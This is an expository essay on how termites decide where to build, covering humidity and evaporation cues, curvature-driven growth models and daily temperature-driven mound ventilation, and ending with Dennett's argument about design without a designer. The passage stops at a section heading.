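A termite at the surface of a mound encounters many changes at once, so it is hard to show that humidity alone would produce the building patterns. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* addresses this problem with a robot that can follow only its programmed rule. The robot worked in a flat arena where two parallel walls represented the end of a tunnel. The floor was absorbent ceramic tile, wet between the walls and dry beyond them. Wet tile loses water at about the same rate as the clay soil of the Namibian mounds, 0.75 grams an hour compared with 0.6.

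The robot picked up a foam block at the back of the tunnel and drove forward in small steps, dripping water and measuring humidity six millimetres above the floor. When the reading fell below 75%, it put the block down against the nearest wall or earlier block and went back for another. A trial ended when the robot had placed 14 blocks or had left no gap wider than five centimetres. The researchers ran at least six trials each in still air, in air from a fan, and in still air with the water tank empty.

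In still air with water, the robot moved further out before each drop and lengthened the tunnel. With the fan on, or with no water, it closed the tunnel. The distance from the original walls to its drop points did not differ significantly between the windy and dry trials, though its work was less tidy in the wind. *M. michaelseni* meets corresponding conditions at different times, and it expands its mound mainly on still nights in the rainy season and builds little on the surface by day or in the dry season.

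The 75% threshold happens to fall between two of the readings from the mounds. In still air, the reading at the rim of a crest is well above 75%, so a worker following the same rule would walk past the rim. With the fan on, the reading at the rim is below 75%, so the worker would stop before reaching it.

The robot shows that the rule is enough to make a tunnel end open or close as real ones do, but not that termites follow it. The researchers chose the threshold, the robot used a camera to help find walls, and a person extended the transparent lid over the tunnel after each block.

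### A nest that grows by its own shape

In the humidity account, soil and air affect each other. Theorists have also left out the air to test how much shape alone could explain. Facchini, Lazarescu and colleagues (2020) did this for *Nasutitermes*, termites that build nests in trees, in *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features of arboreal termite nests*. Earlier observers had seen these termites add material only to the edges of existing walls, which then bent, split and merged into a maze.

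The model contains no termites, only a quantity *f* that is 1 inside a wall and 0 in open air, with the wall's surface where *f* is one half. It changes according to a single equation:

∂f/∂t = −f(1 − f) d Δf − Δ²f

Δ is the Laplacian, which in effect compares the value at a point with the average just around it. At a wall's edge, the point has more air than wall around it, so the average is lower, Δf is negative, and the minus sign makes the wall grow. In a hollow, Δf is positive and the wall recedes. The factor f(1 − f) is zero deep inside a wall and out in the open, so changes driven by curvature happen only near the surface. The last term smooths away fine detail, as the finite size and slightly random placement of pellets would. The only adjustable number is *d*, the strength of the response to curvature.

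The equation also produces a preferred spacing. Take a faint ripple in *f* and let k be 2π divided by the distance between its crests. Close to the surface, the ripple grows at the rate

σ = d k²/4 − k⁴.

In this model, a ripple with wavenumber *k* grows when *k*² is less than *d*/4. It grows fastest when *k*² is *d*/8, which puts the crests 2π√(8/*d*) apart. Quadrupling *d* halves the spacing. Deneubourg's pheromone equations also produce a regular spacing without any worker measuring it, so evenly spaced walls are as compatible with this model as with his.

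The researchers scanned nests of two *Nasutitermes* species with X-rays and compared them with simulated ones. Both the real and simulated nests had a typical distance between walls and many saddle-shaped surfaces with a mean curvature of zero, where the growth term nearly vanishes. But *d* doesn't correspond to anything anyone has measured in termites, and the model cannot make the tiny pores of real walls because it smooths away details finer than a wall's thickness. The researchers also pointed out that termites need not sense curvature. A scent in the soil, or water evaporating from it, would have the same effect if it was strongest where the surface bulged most.

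### Unmarked pellets

Facchini and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments to find out what the termites do sense. They used *Coptotermes gestroi*, a South-East Asian species that damages buildings and that people have carried to most other continents. Its nest contains a scaffold of linked pillars. Each group of 50 workers and five soldiers was given a disk of red clay five centimetres across in a Petri dish. The clay stayed damp throughout because it drew water through 40 small holes from wet cotton underneath.

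The researchers scattered loose grey pellets on the clay. They had taken the pellets from previous experiments and heated them to 100°C for an hour to destroy any scent. In most earlier work, it was hard to tell a cue for digging from a cue for dropping, because a termite usually has to dig before it can build and often drops the soil next to the hole. The loose pellets let workers build without digging. Because the pellets were grey and the clay was red, a computer could locate each pick-up and drop in photographs taken every 20 seconds for at least a day.

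In 16 runs the disk had two clay pillars at its centre, each six millimetres high. Workers picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disk.

Workers might have dropped more pellets in those places only because they spent more time there. To check, the researchers divided each spot's share of the drops by its share of the termites' time. A spot with 1% of the time and 10% of the drops scores ten. Termites spent little time on the pillar tips and just outside the edge of the disk, and scores for dropping there were up to ten times higher than scores for picking up. So these places made loaded workers drop their pellets, rather than simply attracting termites as nest soil does.

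The tip of a pillar is both its highest and most sharply curved part. To separate the effects of height and curvature, Facchini and colleagues replaced the pillars with a wall six millimetres high and 12 long. The top of the wall is the same height along its whole length, but it curves most at its two ends. In seven of 11 runs the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends, which suggests that curvature guides them. That is a modest majority, and the researchers still had to explain the other four runs.

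They also ran their 2020 growth model on 3D scans of the same pillars and walls, taken before the termites arrived. The simulated clay grew roughly where the termites had dropped their pellets. This doesn't prove that curvature is the cue, but the model produced the pattern on the pillars and walls without any other cue.

The edge of the disk didn't fit as easily. It sloped gently down to the plastic and was almost flat to a termite walking across it, yet most drops were there in runs without a pillar or wall. But the edge was also where the wet clay met the dry plastic.

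### Why evaporation follows curvature

Water vapour spreads from where there is more of it to where there is less. Close to the clay, in the slow layer of air, diffusion is the main way it moves, and if the clay stays wet, the humidity *h* at each point soon settles to a steady value. It then satisfies the Laplace equation,

Δh = 0,

which says that as much vapour leaves each small region of air as enters it. The evaporation flux, the rate at which water leaves a unit area of surface, is proportional to how steeply humidity falls away from the surface.

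A wet ball in dry air shows why shape matters. Let its radius be R, the humidity at its surface h_s and the humidity far away h_air. The same total amount of vapour has to pass through every imaginary sphere around the ball. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius r, so the flow through each unit of area shrinks with the square, and this happens if the humidity is

h(r) = h_air + (h_s − h_air) R/r.

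Humidity at the surface therefore falls by (h_s − h_air)/R per unit of distance. The ball's mean curvature is 1/R, so evaporation per unit area is proportional to curvature, as the American chemist Irving Langmuir showed for small drops in 1918. Vapour from a small ball can spread in all directions, while vapour from a patch of a large ball spreads less easily because the patches next to it are also giving off vapour.

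The clay pillars were about three millimetres thick. A wet ball of that thickness, in a room at 70% humidity, would have a humidity gradient at its surface of 30 points divided by its 1.5-millimetre radius, or 20 points per millimetre. Facchini and colleagues solved the Laplace equation numerically on scans of the real clay. *Author Response*, their published reply to reviewers, gives a gradient of about 19 points per millimetre at a pillar tip, 13 at the ends of the wall, ten along its top and one on the flat disk. The close match between the pillar tip and the ball is partly luck, because a pillar tip is not a floating ball.

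The proportion is not exact for other shapes. Flat clay has no curvature but still dries out, and the distance to dry air matters as well as the shape. The tops of the pillars and wall were about 30% closer to the simulated dry air than the disk was, but humidity fell 10 to 20 times more steeply at the tops, so curvature must explain most of the difference.

These figures may also explain why the wall gave mixed results. Humidity falls only about 30% more steeply at the ends than along the rest of the top, so a worker may well drop its first pellet in the middle. That pellet makes a new bump, which loses water faster than the clay around it, and the next pellet is more likely to be dropped there.

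The researchers mapped the evaporation directly by preparing the same dishes without termites and replacing the water with a strong solution of baking soda. The water left the salt behind as it evaporated, so more salt built up where more water escaped. White crusts formed along the edge of the disk and on the tops of the pillars and wall, very close to where the termites had dropped their pellets. They were fainter on the wall than on the pillars, as the calculation predicts.

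The edge of the disk provides the best evidence that termites respond to evaporation rather than curvature, because the two go together everywhere else in the experiment. At the edge, a thin film of wet clay meets dry plastic, and water evaporates quickly. But the floor also changes from clay to plastic there, which a termite could detect by touch. The main experiments varied the shape of the clay but not the humidity of the air. A stronger test would keep the pillars the same and vary the humidity.

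*Author Response* describes something close to such a test, though only as an anecdote. In preliminary trials, termites built far less in a completely closed box, where the air would have become much damper. This is what one would expect if evaporation prompts termites to drop pellets, but it seems to conflict with the Namibian chambers, in which *M. michaelseni* built more in damper air. The species differ, and both results may hold if damp air lets workers out onto the site while a steep drop in humidity makes them let go of their pellets. Building would then be weak in both very dry and saturated air, but the experiments so far have not covered enough humidities to check.

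Termites could probably detect these differences in humidity. Facchini and colleagues estimate that even over the flat clay, where the drop is gentlest, humidity in the real dishes changed by about 15 points per millimetre, and a termite's antenna is about 1.5 millimetres long. The change was steeper than in their simulation because the layer of slow air was only about two millimetres thick, much thinner than the simulated one. In other researchers' tests, almost all the termites of a very close relative, the Formosan termite *C. formosanus*, moved into a chamber at 98% humidity and left those at 75% or less.

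### Digging in hollows, dropping on tips

Calovi and colleagues found that termites were most active in hollows, while Facchini and colleagues found that they dropped soil most often on bumps. Part of the confusion comes from the word "curvature". High curvature meant a hollow for Calovi and colleagues, but a bulging edge in the 2020 growth model. The paper introducing that model cited Calovi's result as support for the idea that curvature guides building, although the model adds soil where Calovi's termites were least active.

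Facchini and colleagues later proposed that the two experiments measured different behaviour. Calovi's termites had no loose pellets, so they had to dig before they could drop anything, and the analysis counted digging and dropping together. If most of the measured activity was digging, both results could be explained by hollows attracting diggers and bumps attracting workers carrying pellets. Their own experiments gave some support to this. Workers often dug at the base of the wall, where the clay forms a hollow, and in trials without loose pellets they usually started digging right above the holes that supplied water.

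Evaporation could then guide both digging and building. Hollows trap vapour, so the clay there dries slowly, and workers that dig towards damper ground will end up digging there. Bumps dry quickly, and workers that drop their loads where water escapes fastest will build on them. Hollows would get deeper and bumps higher. This would also answer the objection that digging and building should cancel each other out, since evaporation would lead workers to dig and build in different places.

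The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it on Calovi's surface. Calovi and colleagues observed by eye that termites dropped soil right beside the digging sites, which could fit the explanation because the rim of a fresh hole is a damp, sharp edge. *Author Response* is cautious on this point, because the two groups used different species and Facchini and colleagues could not determine the humidity in Calovi's closed box. The obvious next experiment is to scatter loose, sterilised pellets on the printed surface and count picks and drops separately.

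### What is left of the cement pheromone

Facchini and colleagues conclude that termites don't need a cement pheromone to choose where to start building. This is well supported for *C. gestroi* on damp clay with pillars, because the clay was fresh and the pellets were sterile. It goes against the original claim that workers begin by dropping pellets more or less at random and need scent to turn a chance clump into a pillar, since the site was not a matter of chance when a pillar was already there.

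The evidence is weaker for later stages of building. A sterile pellet may pick up scent once a worker has carried it in its mouth. Facchini and colleagues didn't test whether later workers responded to something earlier workers had added, and their claim covers only the early choice of sites. In nature, the soil under a growing wall often has no steady supply of water, and evaporation there continues only while fresh pellets are still moist. A volatile pheromone in the pellets would behave in almost the same way, and the researchers admit that the two would be very hard to tell apart. Bardunias and colleagues see a worse problem for the pheromone explanation. Workers on a mound have to cross soil laid earlier to reach the current edge, and a scent that works as well in Bruinsma's week-old soil as in fresh soil can't guide them there. Bruinsma's reply is that wetter soil smells more strongly,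 but that would make the scent merely a sign of moisture.

These experiments do not rule out other uses of scent. Workers may still follow scent trails to a building site, and scents may help gather them there. None of the arenas contained a queen, so her scent may still set the position of her chamber wall, as Bruinsma proposed.

Species may also differ in how much they rely on cement pheromone. Turner suggested in 2011 that *M. natalensis* relies on it more than *M. michaelseni* does, which would be an alternative to Carey and colleagues' explanation that the two differ in their response to dry air. The strongest test of sterile pellets used a species that doesn't build mounds.

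The other gap is size, since Facchini's groups had 50 workers and a disk five centimetres wide, while a million or more termites build a mound over many years. Only the humidity readings and the plastic cups come from actual mounds, and they concern the outer surface, where damp air meets dry. Most of a mound's passages lie deep inside, where the air is close to saturated and workers may find no steep drop in humidity. Bardunias and colleagues think other cues must guide the remodelling there, perhaps touch and crowding, as in the tunnels of underground termites. Facchini and colleagues hope evaporation can explain much of the variety of nests, with help from air currents and the colony's heat. But they say researchers still need to test how finely termites can sense humidity differences in nearly saturated air.

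## How mounds are ventilated and how airflow shapes them

The air inside a mound has to move, or the colony and its fungus would suffocate, yet many mounds have no visible openings. Biologists have proposed that the colony's heat, the wind, or the daily rise and fall of the outside temperature moves the air. Direct measurements in two species favour the daily temperature cycle. Some of the same researchers have built a model in which moving air carries smells that prompt workers to build, so the mound and the airflow shape each other.

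### Two stages of gas exchange

The Swiss biologist Martin Lüscher estimated that a colony of two million termites, weighing 20 kilograms, needs about 240 litres of oxygen a day. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues, who report his estimate, add that the air in a nest typically contains about 2% less oxygen than the air outside. If each litre of fresh air loses 0.02 litres of oxygen in the nest, the colony needs 12,000 litres of fresh air a day. Large mounds of *Macrotermes jeanneli*, an East African species, give off between 800 and 1,500 litres of carbon dioxide a day.

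Gas leaves a mound in two stages, first travelling from the nest to the channels near the surface and then passing through the outer wall. The first stage needs moving air because diffusion is far too slow. Gas takes about four days to diffuse two metres, while a current of one centimetre a second covers that distance in less than three and a half minutes.

The second stage, gas exchange through the mound's wall, can happen without wind. *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (King, Ocko and Mahadevan, 2017) reports this for *Odontotermes obesus*, whose mound walls are more than a third air by volume but have pores only about five thousandths of a millimetre across. The researchers cut a hollow cone 20 centimetres tall from a mound, sealed the bottom and injected cooking gas, which diffused out through the wall over about two hours. They compare the wall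 to a "breathable windbreaker" because wind pushes very little air through it. The strongest winds near these mounds, about 5 metres a second, exert a pressure of at most 15 pascals, which would push air through the wall at only a hundredth of a millimetre a second.

### What could drive the air

In 1961, Lüscher proposed that *M. natalensis* colonies drive their own ventilation. The termites and fungus warm the air in the nest, and the warm air rises through the middle of the mound, cools near the surface and sinks back down. Engineers call this loop a thermosiphon. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard study* describes the Eastgate Centre, a building in Harare that opened in 1996, as modelled on Lüscher's idea. Korb and Linsenmair later proposed two modes of ventilation for *M. bellicosus*, one driven by outside heat during the day and one similar to Lüscher's.

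Turner injected tracer gas into *M. michaelseni* mounds and recorded how long it took to leave and where it came out. The gas cleared faster when the wind blew, and he concluded in 2001 that gusts push the air inside back and forth. In an article for The Conversation, he called this the termites' "clever trick" for using the energy in turbulent wind. Craig explains in *Can termites teach us to build environmentally friendly communities?* that the air need not travel through the whole mound to ventilate it. The back-and-forth motion mixes stale air from the nest with air higher up, and carbon dioxide then diffuses out through the porous shell.

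These researchers all inferred the airflow from other measurements, such as temperature, tracer gas or carbon dioxide. Measuring it directly can distinguish between the explanations because each predicts a different flow.

| What drives the air | Expected flow | In a mound without termites |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the colony | Up the centre and down the edges at all hours | Stops |
| Wind | Back and forth, stronger in gusts | Continues |
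| Daily temperature cycle | Up the edges by day and down them at night | Continues |

### The daily reversal

An *O. obesus* mound has a wide central chimney and about seven buttresses, or flutes, each with a large channel inside. King and colleagues built a probe for these channels out of three glass beads in a row, each 0.3 millimetres wide. The middle bead gives off a brief pulse of heat, and the air is moving toward whichever outer bead warms up more. Termites tended to attack anything in the channel within ten minutes and plaster it with mud, so the researchers took each reading in under five minutes and never used the same flute twice.

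According to Craig, their first probe could detect only sloshing, and they returned from India with data that seemed to contradict Turner. After redesigning the probe to measure steady flow, they thought colony heat was the most likely cause, and they chose mounds in a forest, sheltered from sun and wind. Unexpectedly, in 78 flutes of 25 mounds, air moved slowly upwards by day and faster downwards at night. The speeds were a few centimetres a second, though many of the night readings exceeded the probe's reliable range. The irregular shape of the channels could throw off a single reading by a factor of two, but it could not make an upward flow register as a downward one.

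The cycle starts because solid soil damps the daily temperature swing, which shrinks to about a third of its size with every 12 centimetres or so of depth and has almost disappeared half a metre down. The slender flutes therefore follow the outside temperature while the thick centre lags behind.

In the morning the flutes warm up, and the air in their channels becomes lighter than the air in the chimney and rises. The channels join the chimney at the top of the mound and in the nest, so cooler air sinks down the chimney to replace the rising air. This daytime flow is weak, and carbon dioxide builds up in the nest. In one mound sampled every 15 minutes for most of a day, it reached nearly 6%, compared with a fraction of 1% in the chimney 1.5 metres above the ground and about 0.04% in ordinary air.

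In the evening the flutes cool until they are colder than the centre, and the loop reverses. Air sinks in the flutes and rises in the chimney, carrying stale air from the nest. The carbon dioxide level in the chimney rises quickly, then falls gradually as the gas escapes through the walls. In *How termites ventilate*, from Harvard's engineering school, Mahadevan says that the mound "'breathes' once a day, so to speak". The flow depends on the temperature continuing to change and would stop if the whole mound reached one temperature.

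King and colleagues also calculated whether such small temperature differences could move the air this fast. They treated the loop as a pipe of radius *r* and height *h*, with one side warmer than the other by ΔT. Warm air expands by a fraction α for each degree, so the two columns of air differ in weight, and this produces a driving pressure of ραΔT*gh*, where ρ is the density of air and *g* is gravity. The resistance of the pipe grows with its total length, 2*h*, and with the viscosity of air, μ. The speed comes out as

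V = ραΔT g r² / 16μ.

The height cancels because a taller loop has more driving pressure but also more resistance. A difference of 3°C in a pipe with a radius of three centimetres gives about 35 centimetres a second, roughly ten times the measured speed. Real channels have narrow stretches, and since the speed depends on the square of the radius, a pipe with a radius of one centimetre would give only about 4 centimetres a second. The calculation shows that the temperature differences are large enough to drive the flow, but the calculated speed is too sensitive to the radius to be a precise prediction.

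### The dead mound

One of the mounds in the forest was intact but abandoned. King and colleagues could leave their probes inside it for days because no termites repaired the holes they had cut. Four of the five flutes they measured followed the same daily pattern as those of living mounds. In a living mound, the nest was nearly always the coolest part of the central axis, the opposite of what Lüscher's explanation requires. King and colleagues ruled out colony heat as the main cause.

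The air in the dead mound moved much more slowly at night than the air in living ones. Heat from the colony might account for some of the difference, because warm air from a nest would rise up the chimney, in the same direction as the night flow. The dead mound's passages could also have been narrower, and one mound isn't enough to tell. The comparison is strong evidence that the daily reversal of airflow doesn't need living termites, but weaker evidence that their heat adds nothing to it.

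In India, wind had no detectable effect on airflow inside the mounds. A powerful fan just outside a mound produced no fluctuations in this flow, and natural fluctuations were about a millimetre a second. But the forest where the mounds were studied has little wind, so it was not the best place to test Turner's explanation.

### The same cycle in the savannah

The researchers, now joined by Turner, repeated the measurements in Namibia on *M. michaelseni*, the species he had studied. Its mounds have no flutes and stand in open savannah, where the temperature changed by 15 to 20°C over the day. *Solar powered ventilation of African termite* (Ocko et al., 2017) reports 121 measurements from about 30 mounds. The air again circulated on a daily schedule, but the position of the sun also mattered. In the early morning and late afternoon, the air rises on the side that faces the sun and sinks on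 the other. The researchers used the time of day and the side of the mound to estimate the temperature difference between a channel and the centre, and this estimate correlated with the airflow at 0.76. Without the side of the mound, the correlation fell to 0.63.

The ventilation mechanism needs a daily swing in temperature, which sunshine can strengthen. Craig, who teaches architecture, dislikes the phrase "solar-powered" because it suggests that the air would stop moving on a cloudy day. The Indian mounds stood in shade, and when King and colleagues hung a tarpaulin over the dead mound for a day, the general pattern in the flute they were measuring did not change, although some midday details disappeared.

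Wind had some effect on the airflow in mounds in Namibia. Fluctuations in the flow reached about one centimetre a second, but over the whole day they had no significant correlation with the wind outside. Between 11 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, when the wind is usually stronger, the correlation was 0.51. The effect appeared only when the wind exceeded about 3 metres a second, and the fluctuations were smaller than the average flow 90% of the time. In earlier readings around some 400 mounds, the wind exceeded 3 metres a second about 15% of the time at a height of 2.5 metres, and almost never at half a metre.

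Turner's tracer gas may still have cleared faster in the wind. *Solar powered ventilation of African termite* suggests that both results could be right at different times of year. The researchers worked in April and May, in the dry season, when termites build little. In the rainy season, active building sites often have holes about five millimetres across, and smoke the researchers injected into a mound came out near them. Wind could have a larger effect on a mound with openings like these, but nobody has repeated the direct measurements in the rainy season.

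### Which stage limits the exchange

The carbon dioxide readings show which of the two stages is slower. Suppose a colony produces the gas at a steady rate P, and each stage resists its passage, R₁ from the nest to the surface channels and R₂ through the wall. The difference between the nest and the outside air is then

c_nest − c_outside = P(R₁ + R₂).

A stage with more resistance accounts for more of the total drop. In the Indian mound by day, nearly all of the drop was between the nest and the chimney, so transport inside the mound was the bottleneck. The equation is only approximate for the daytime case because the gas was still building up. At night, the current removed this bottleneck.

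In a Namibian mound about three metres tall, carbon dioxide stayed close to 5% day and night, both in the nest and at two heights in the chimney. It was between 4 and 6% just inside the outer wall of several other mounds. Nearly all of the drop in carbon dioxide between the nest and the outside air was therefore across the wall. A thinner or more porous wall would have lowered the level in this nest, but faster circulation inside the mound would hardly have changed it.

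X-ray scans are consistent with this. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues report that small pores make up 6.6 to 8.6% of the material in *O. obesus* mounds but only about 1 to 2% in *M. michaelseni* mounds. Their figure for *O. obesus* is far below King and colleagues' 37 to 47%, presumably because the scans miss the finest pores, so neither number fully measures how easily gas gets out.

According to *The architectural design of smart ventilation and drainage systems in termite nests*, some species open and close millimetre-sized holes in the outer wall in response to the carbon dioxide in the nest and the breeze outside. *O. obesus* closed even the narrow holes that King and colleagues drilled for gas sampling, but *M. michaelseni* left such holes open. Oberst and colleagues note that *M. bellicosus* builds closed mounds in the Guinean region of West Africa and mounds with openings near the base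 in Uganda. In the mounds of *Cubitermes* and the Australian magnetic termite, *Amitermes meridionalis*, gas moves mainly by diffusion.

Karibi-Botoye and colleagues call the daily temperature cycle the most widely accepted explanation of ventilation, and King and colleagues expect it to drive airflow in most massive mounds without openings. This explanation has the best evidence of the three, but the direct measurements cover only two species.

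### Temperature is a separate problem

Turner showed in 1994 that *Odontotermes transvaalensis* mounds can control nest temperature without ventilation. A large mass of soil warms and cools slowly, which largely explains why nest temperatures vary by no more than 4°C in a day. Larger mounds keep steadier temperatures because they have less surface area for their mass. In one comparison that Karibi-Botoye and colleagues cite, nest temperatures varied by 2.5°C in large mounds and 6°C in small ones.

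The Namibian mounds had nearly the same carbon dioxide level everywhere, although their centre and edges differed in temperature. Soil holds roughly a thousand times as much heat as the same volume of air, so a current that thoroughly mixes the gases barely affects the temperature of the walls.

Nests in inhabited mounds are between 1.4 and 6.1°C warmer than those in uninhabited ones. Lüscher was therefore right that the colony warms its nest, although this heat does not drive the daily reversal of airflow. The outside climate still sets the baseline temperature, so mounds in warmer places are warmer inside.

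Ventilation can also cool the nest. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature* compared closed *M. michaelseni* mounds with open *M. subhyalinus* mounds beside them in the same savannah. Nest temperatures followed a similar daily rhythm in both, but they were always lower in the open mounds, by about 1.5 to 4°C according to Karibi-Botoye and colleagues. The termites covered the sensors with soil, which probably slightly affected the size of the measured daily swings.

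People often describe mounds as homeostatic, meaning that they keep an internal condition within limits while the surroundings change. This describes nest temperature well but carbon dioxide poorly, at least in the Indian mound, where the level in the nest climbed to nearly 6% by day and dropped again every night.

### When the air shapes the mound

According to Craig, Mahadevan became interested in ventilation because he wanted to know how mounds grow. In Deneubourg's model of pillars, scent spreads through still air, but the air in a real mound moves and carries scent with it. *Morphogenesis of termite mounds* (Ocko, Heyde and Mahadevan, 2019) treats the mound as a porous solid and combines the movement of heat and scent through it with a simple description of how termites build.

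Harvard SEAS's *How termite mounds get their shape* (2019) describes a feedback loop between a mound's airflow and its shape. Changes in the outside temperature make air flow inside the mound, and the air carries pheromones and waste gases such as carbon dioxide. Workers respond to these odours by altering the mound, which changes the flow of heat and air and therefore where the odours go.

Four equations can describe the loop. The first three state the physics in textbook form rather than in the paper's notation, and the fourth is one of the simplest building rules that would complete the loop.

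u = −(K/μ)(∇p − ραgT ẑ), with ∇·u = 0

∂T/∂t + b u·∇T = κ∇²T

∂c/∂t + u·∇c = D∇²c

V = k(c − c*)

The first equation gives the velocity of the air, u. Air flows from high pressure *p* to low pressure, warm air tends to rise (ẑ points upwards), and the permeability K measures how easily the mound lets air through. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much air enters each small region as leaves it. The second equation gives the temperature T, which changes as heat spreads through the soil at a rate set by κ. The air also carries some heat, but *b* is tiny because air holds little heat. The temperature at the outer surface follows the daily cycle.

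In the third equation, *c* is the strength of the odour. The nest produces the odour, the air carries it along (the term with u), and it spreads by diffusion at a rate set by D. In the last equation, V is the speed at which the surface of the mound moves outwards. Workers add soil where the odour is stronger than a threshold *c** and remove it where the odour is weaker, and *k* measures how fast they work. This is the only equation that describes the termites' behaviour, and it contains neither temperature nor airflow.

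Suppose first that the air is still. Odour spreads evenly from a nest at ground level, and if the soil and the open air slow it equally, its strength at distance *r* is S/(2πDr), where S is the rate at which the nest produces it. Workers keep adding soil until the odour at the surface has dropped to the threshold, so the mound becomes a dome of radius

r* = S / (2πDc*).

A colony that produces twice as much odour builds a dome twice as wide, and so does a colony whose workers respond to odour half as strong.

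Air circulating through a mound passes through the nest at the bottom and leaves upwards, through the flutes by day and the chimney at night. It carries odour further up than sideways, so the mound grows taller than it is wide. The strength of this effect depends on the ratio UL/D, which compares transport by airflow with diffusion, where U is the air speed, L is the distance and D is the odour's diffusion coefficient. In an open channel a metre long, with air moving at a centimetre a second, the ratio is about 600, so the current carries almost all of the odour. The effect is weaker over the whole mound because much of the mound is solid soil. The mound's shape also affects the airflow, because a taller, thinner mound follows the outside temperature more closely.

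Ocko and colleagues reduced their model to a few ratios of this general kind, in which the units cancel. By varying these ratios, they obtained both tall, narrow mounds and small, compact ones, and they report that the model covers the range of shapes found in nature. They also suggest that a species' characteristic mound could evolve if its colonies produced more odour or its workers responded differently. In a conference abstract with the same title, Heyde, Ocko and Mahadevan add that the model yields simple laws relating a mound's shape and the time it takes to build. An extended version with a three-dimensional interior produces floors and ramps, as does the 2021 model of *Apicotermes* nests.

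The comparison with real mounds mostly shows that the model can make a range of shapes like those found in Africa, Asia, Australia and South America. A model with several adjustable numbers can match many outlines, so a stricter test is needed. Researchers would measure the odour, the permeability and the workers' response in one mound, then predict its shape before looking at it. *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds* notes that nobody has found a definite correlation between species and mound shape. The model is consistent with this, because its shapes depend as much on the surroundings as on the workers. But the lack of correlation also makes a species' usual shape a poor check on the model's adjustable numbers.

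### Rules that do not mention air

In the model, workers respond to odour and build a structure that moves air, without detecting poor ventilation or trying to improve it. Harvard's account of the model is therefore slightly misleading when it describes termites as adjusting an overheated section "to reduce temperature", though the temperature may well fall afterwards.

Not every simple rule would produce a ventilated mound. In his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Studies in living porous media*, Ocko simulated a general porous material in which the flow and the material change each other. An initially uniform material developed open channels when solid matter accumulated away from the flow, and walls when it accumulated where the flow was strongest. The two cases differed only in how the material responded to the flow. Termites that responded to airflow the wrong way could build just as much and block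 their colony's air supply.

### What the model leaves untested

Neither the model nor the airflow measurements tested whether real workers build more where the odour is stronger. The model doesn't require a special cement pheromone, since a general colony smell could provide the cue. It is also compatible with the evaporation cue that Facchini and colleagues propose, because workers could respond to evaporation when placing a pellet and to colony odour when choosing which part of the mound to work on.

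Carbon dioxide is an unlikely building cue in Namibia. If its level is close to 5% in the nest, the chimney and just inside the wall, a worker inside the mound can learn almost nothing from it about where to build. Any other long-lasting gas from the nest would probably be just as well mixed. The model's cue would have to fade quickly, or workers would have to detect it where the mound's air meets the air outside. Another problem is that *M. michaelseni* builds mainly in the rainy season, but the researchers measured airflow in its mounds in the dry season.

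The model also starts with termites that already build mounds. Professional Pest Manager's *Termite Mounds* cites research on Australian *Coptotermes* suggesting that climate and soil alone cannot explain why some species began to build mounds and others did not.

The effects of odour and moisture are hard to separate here, as they were with Bruinsma's scented soil. *Bi-layered architecture facilitates high strength and ventilation in nest mounds of fungus-farming* reports humidity above 98% inside mounds, so air that carries colony odour to the surface also carries water vapour there. An experiment could separate the two by piping nest air to one building site on a mound and clean air of the same humidity, temperature and speed to another, then weighing the soil that workers leave at each.

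## Dennett's view: good design without anyone who understands it

The termites in Ocko and colleagues' model respond only to odour, yet they build a mound that moves air. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, argued for some forty years that such a good fit between a structure and its use is not a sign that somebody planned it. Before Darwin, most people who noticed this kind of fit thought it was. Termite mounds became one of Dennett's favourite examples. His argument begins with an older dispute about eyes and telescopes.

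### The telescope and the hinge

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley pointed out that an eye and a telescope both bend light according to the same laws, and that the parts of each suit that job. The telescope had a maker who wanted to see distant things, and Paley thought there was "precisely the same proof" that the eye had a maker who wanted animals to see, as Wasserman (2025) recounts in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*. Paley also considered, but rejected, the possibility that living species are the survivors of a vast number of forms, most of which died out because they could not live or breed.

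Paley also wrote about animal instincts, and he took an animal that acts well without knowing why as further evidence of a maker who did know. So the termites' ignorance would not have troubled him, and the experiments on damp air and curved clay do not weaken his inference. Answering him requires explaining how workers could have acquired such useful responses if nobody chose them.

Darwin gave that explanation. He wrote that once we know about natural selection, we can no longer argue that the hinge of a bivalve shell "must have been made by an intelligent being", as a door hinge was.

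An example with invented numbers shows how natural selection works in a few steps. Suppose one termite colony in a thousand has workers that inherit a slightly different response to damp air. Their mounds lose a little less water, so these colonies found 10% more successful daughter colonies than the others do. The ratio of the new kind to the old then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The new kind makes up just over half of all colonies after 73 generations and all but one in a thousand after 145. At 20 years a generation, reaching half takes less than 1,500 years, and some mounds are older than that. Real populations change less regularly, and a rare variant may die out early by chance.

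The only fact about mounds in this calculation is the 10%. The result would be the same whatever made the new mounds do better, and even if they were not mounds.

### A strange inversion of reasoning

In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that Darwin's theory would mean something completely ignorant could produce "a perfect and beautiful machine". He called this a strange inversion of reasoning and thought it absurd. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), accepts the description and argues that the inversion is correct.

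He pairs it with a similar one by the mathematician Alan Turing. In the 1930s, computers were people who did calculations for a living, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that they did not need to understand the work. *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett's 2012 article for The Atlantic, describes how Turing broke each step into simpler ones. If a person had trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, for example, the comparison could be split into several smaller ones that anyone could get right. Once every step was simple enough, a machine could do them all and produce perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

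Dennett calls what the two inversions have in common "competence without comprehension". He thinks people resist the idea partly because of school, where children are supposed to become competent through understanding.

Dennett himself raises an objection. Turing and the programmers who followed him understood arithmetic, so a calculator shows that a device can do arithmetic without understanding it, but not that the device could exist without a designer who does. Dennett replies that computers can learn and alter themselves, and may leave their original design far behind. That is true, but someone still built the first one. Only Darwin's inversion removes the designer. The termite case needs both inversions, because Turing's explains how a worker can do its job without understanding mounds, and Darwin's explains how it came to have a job that suits the colony.

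### Reasons that nobody has

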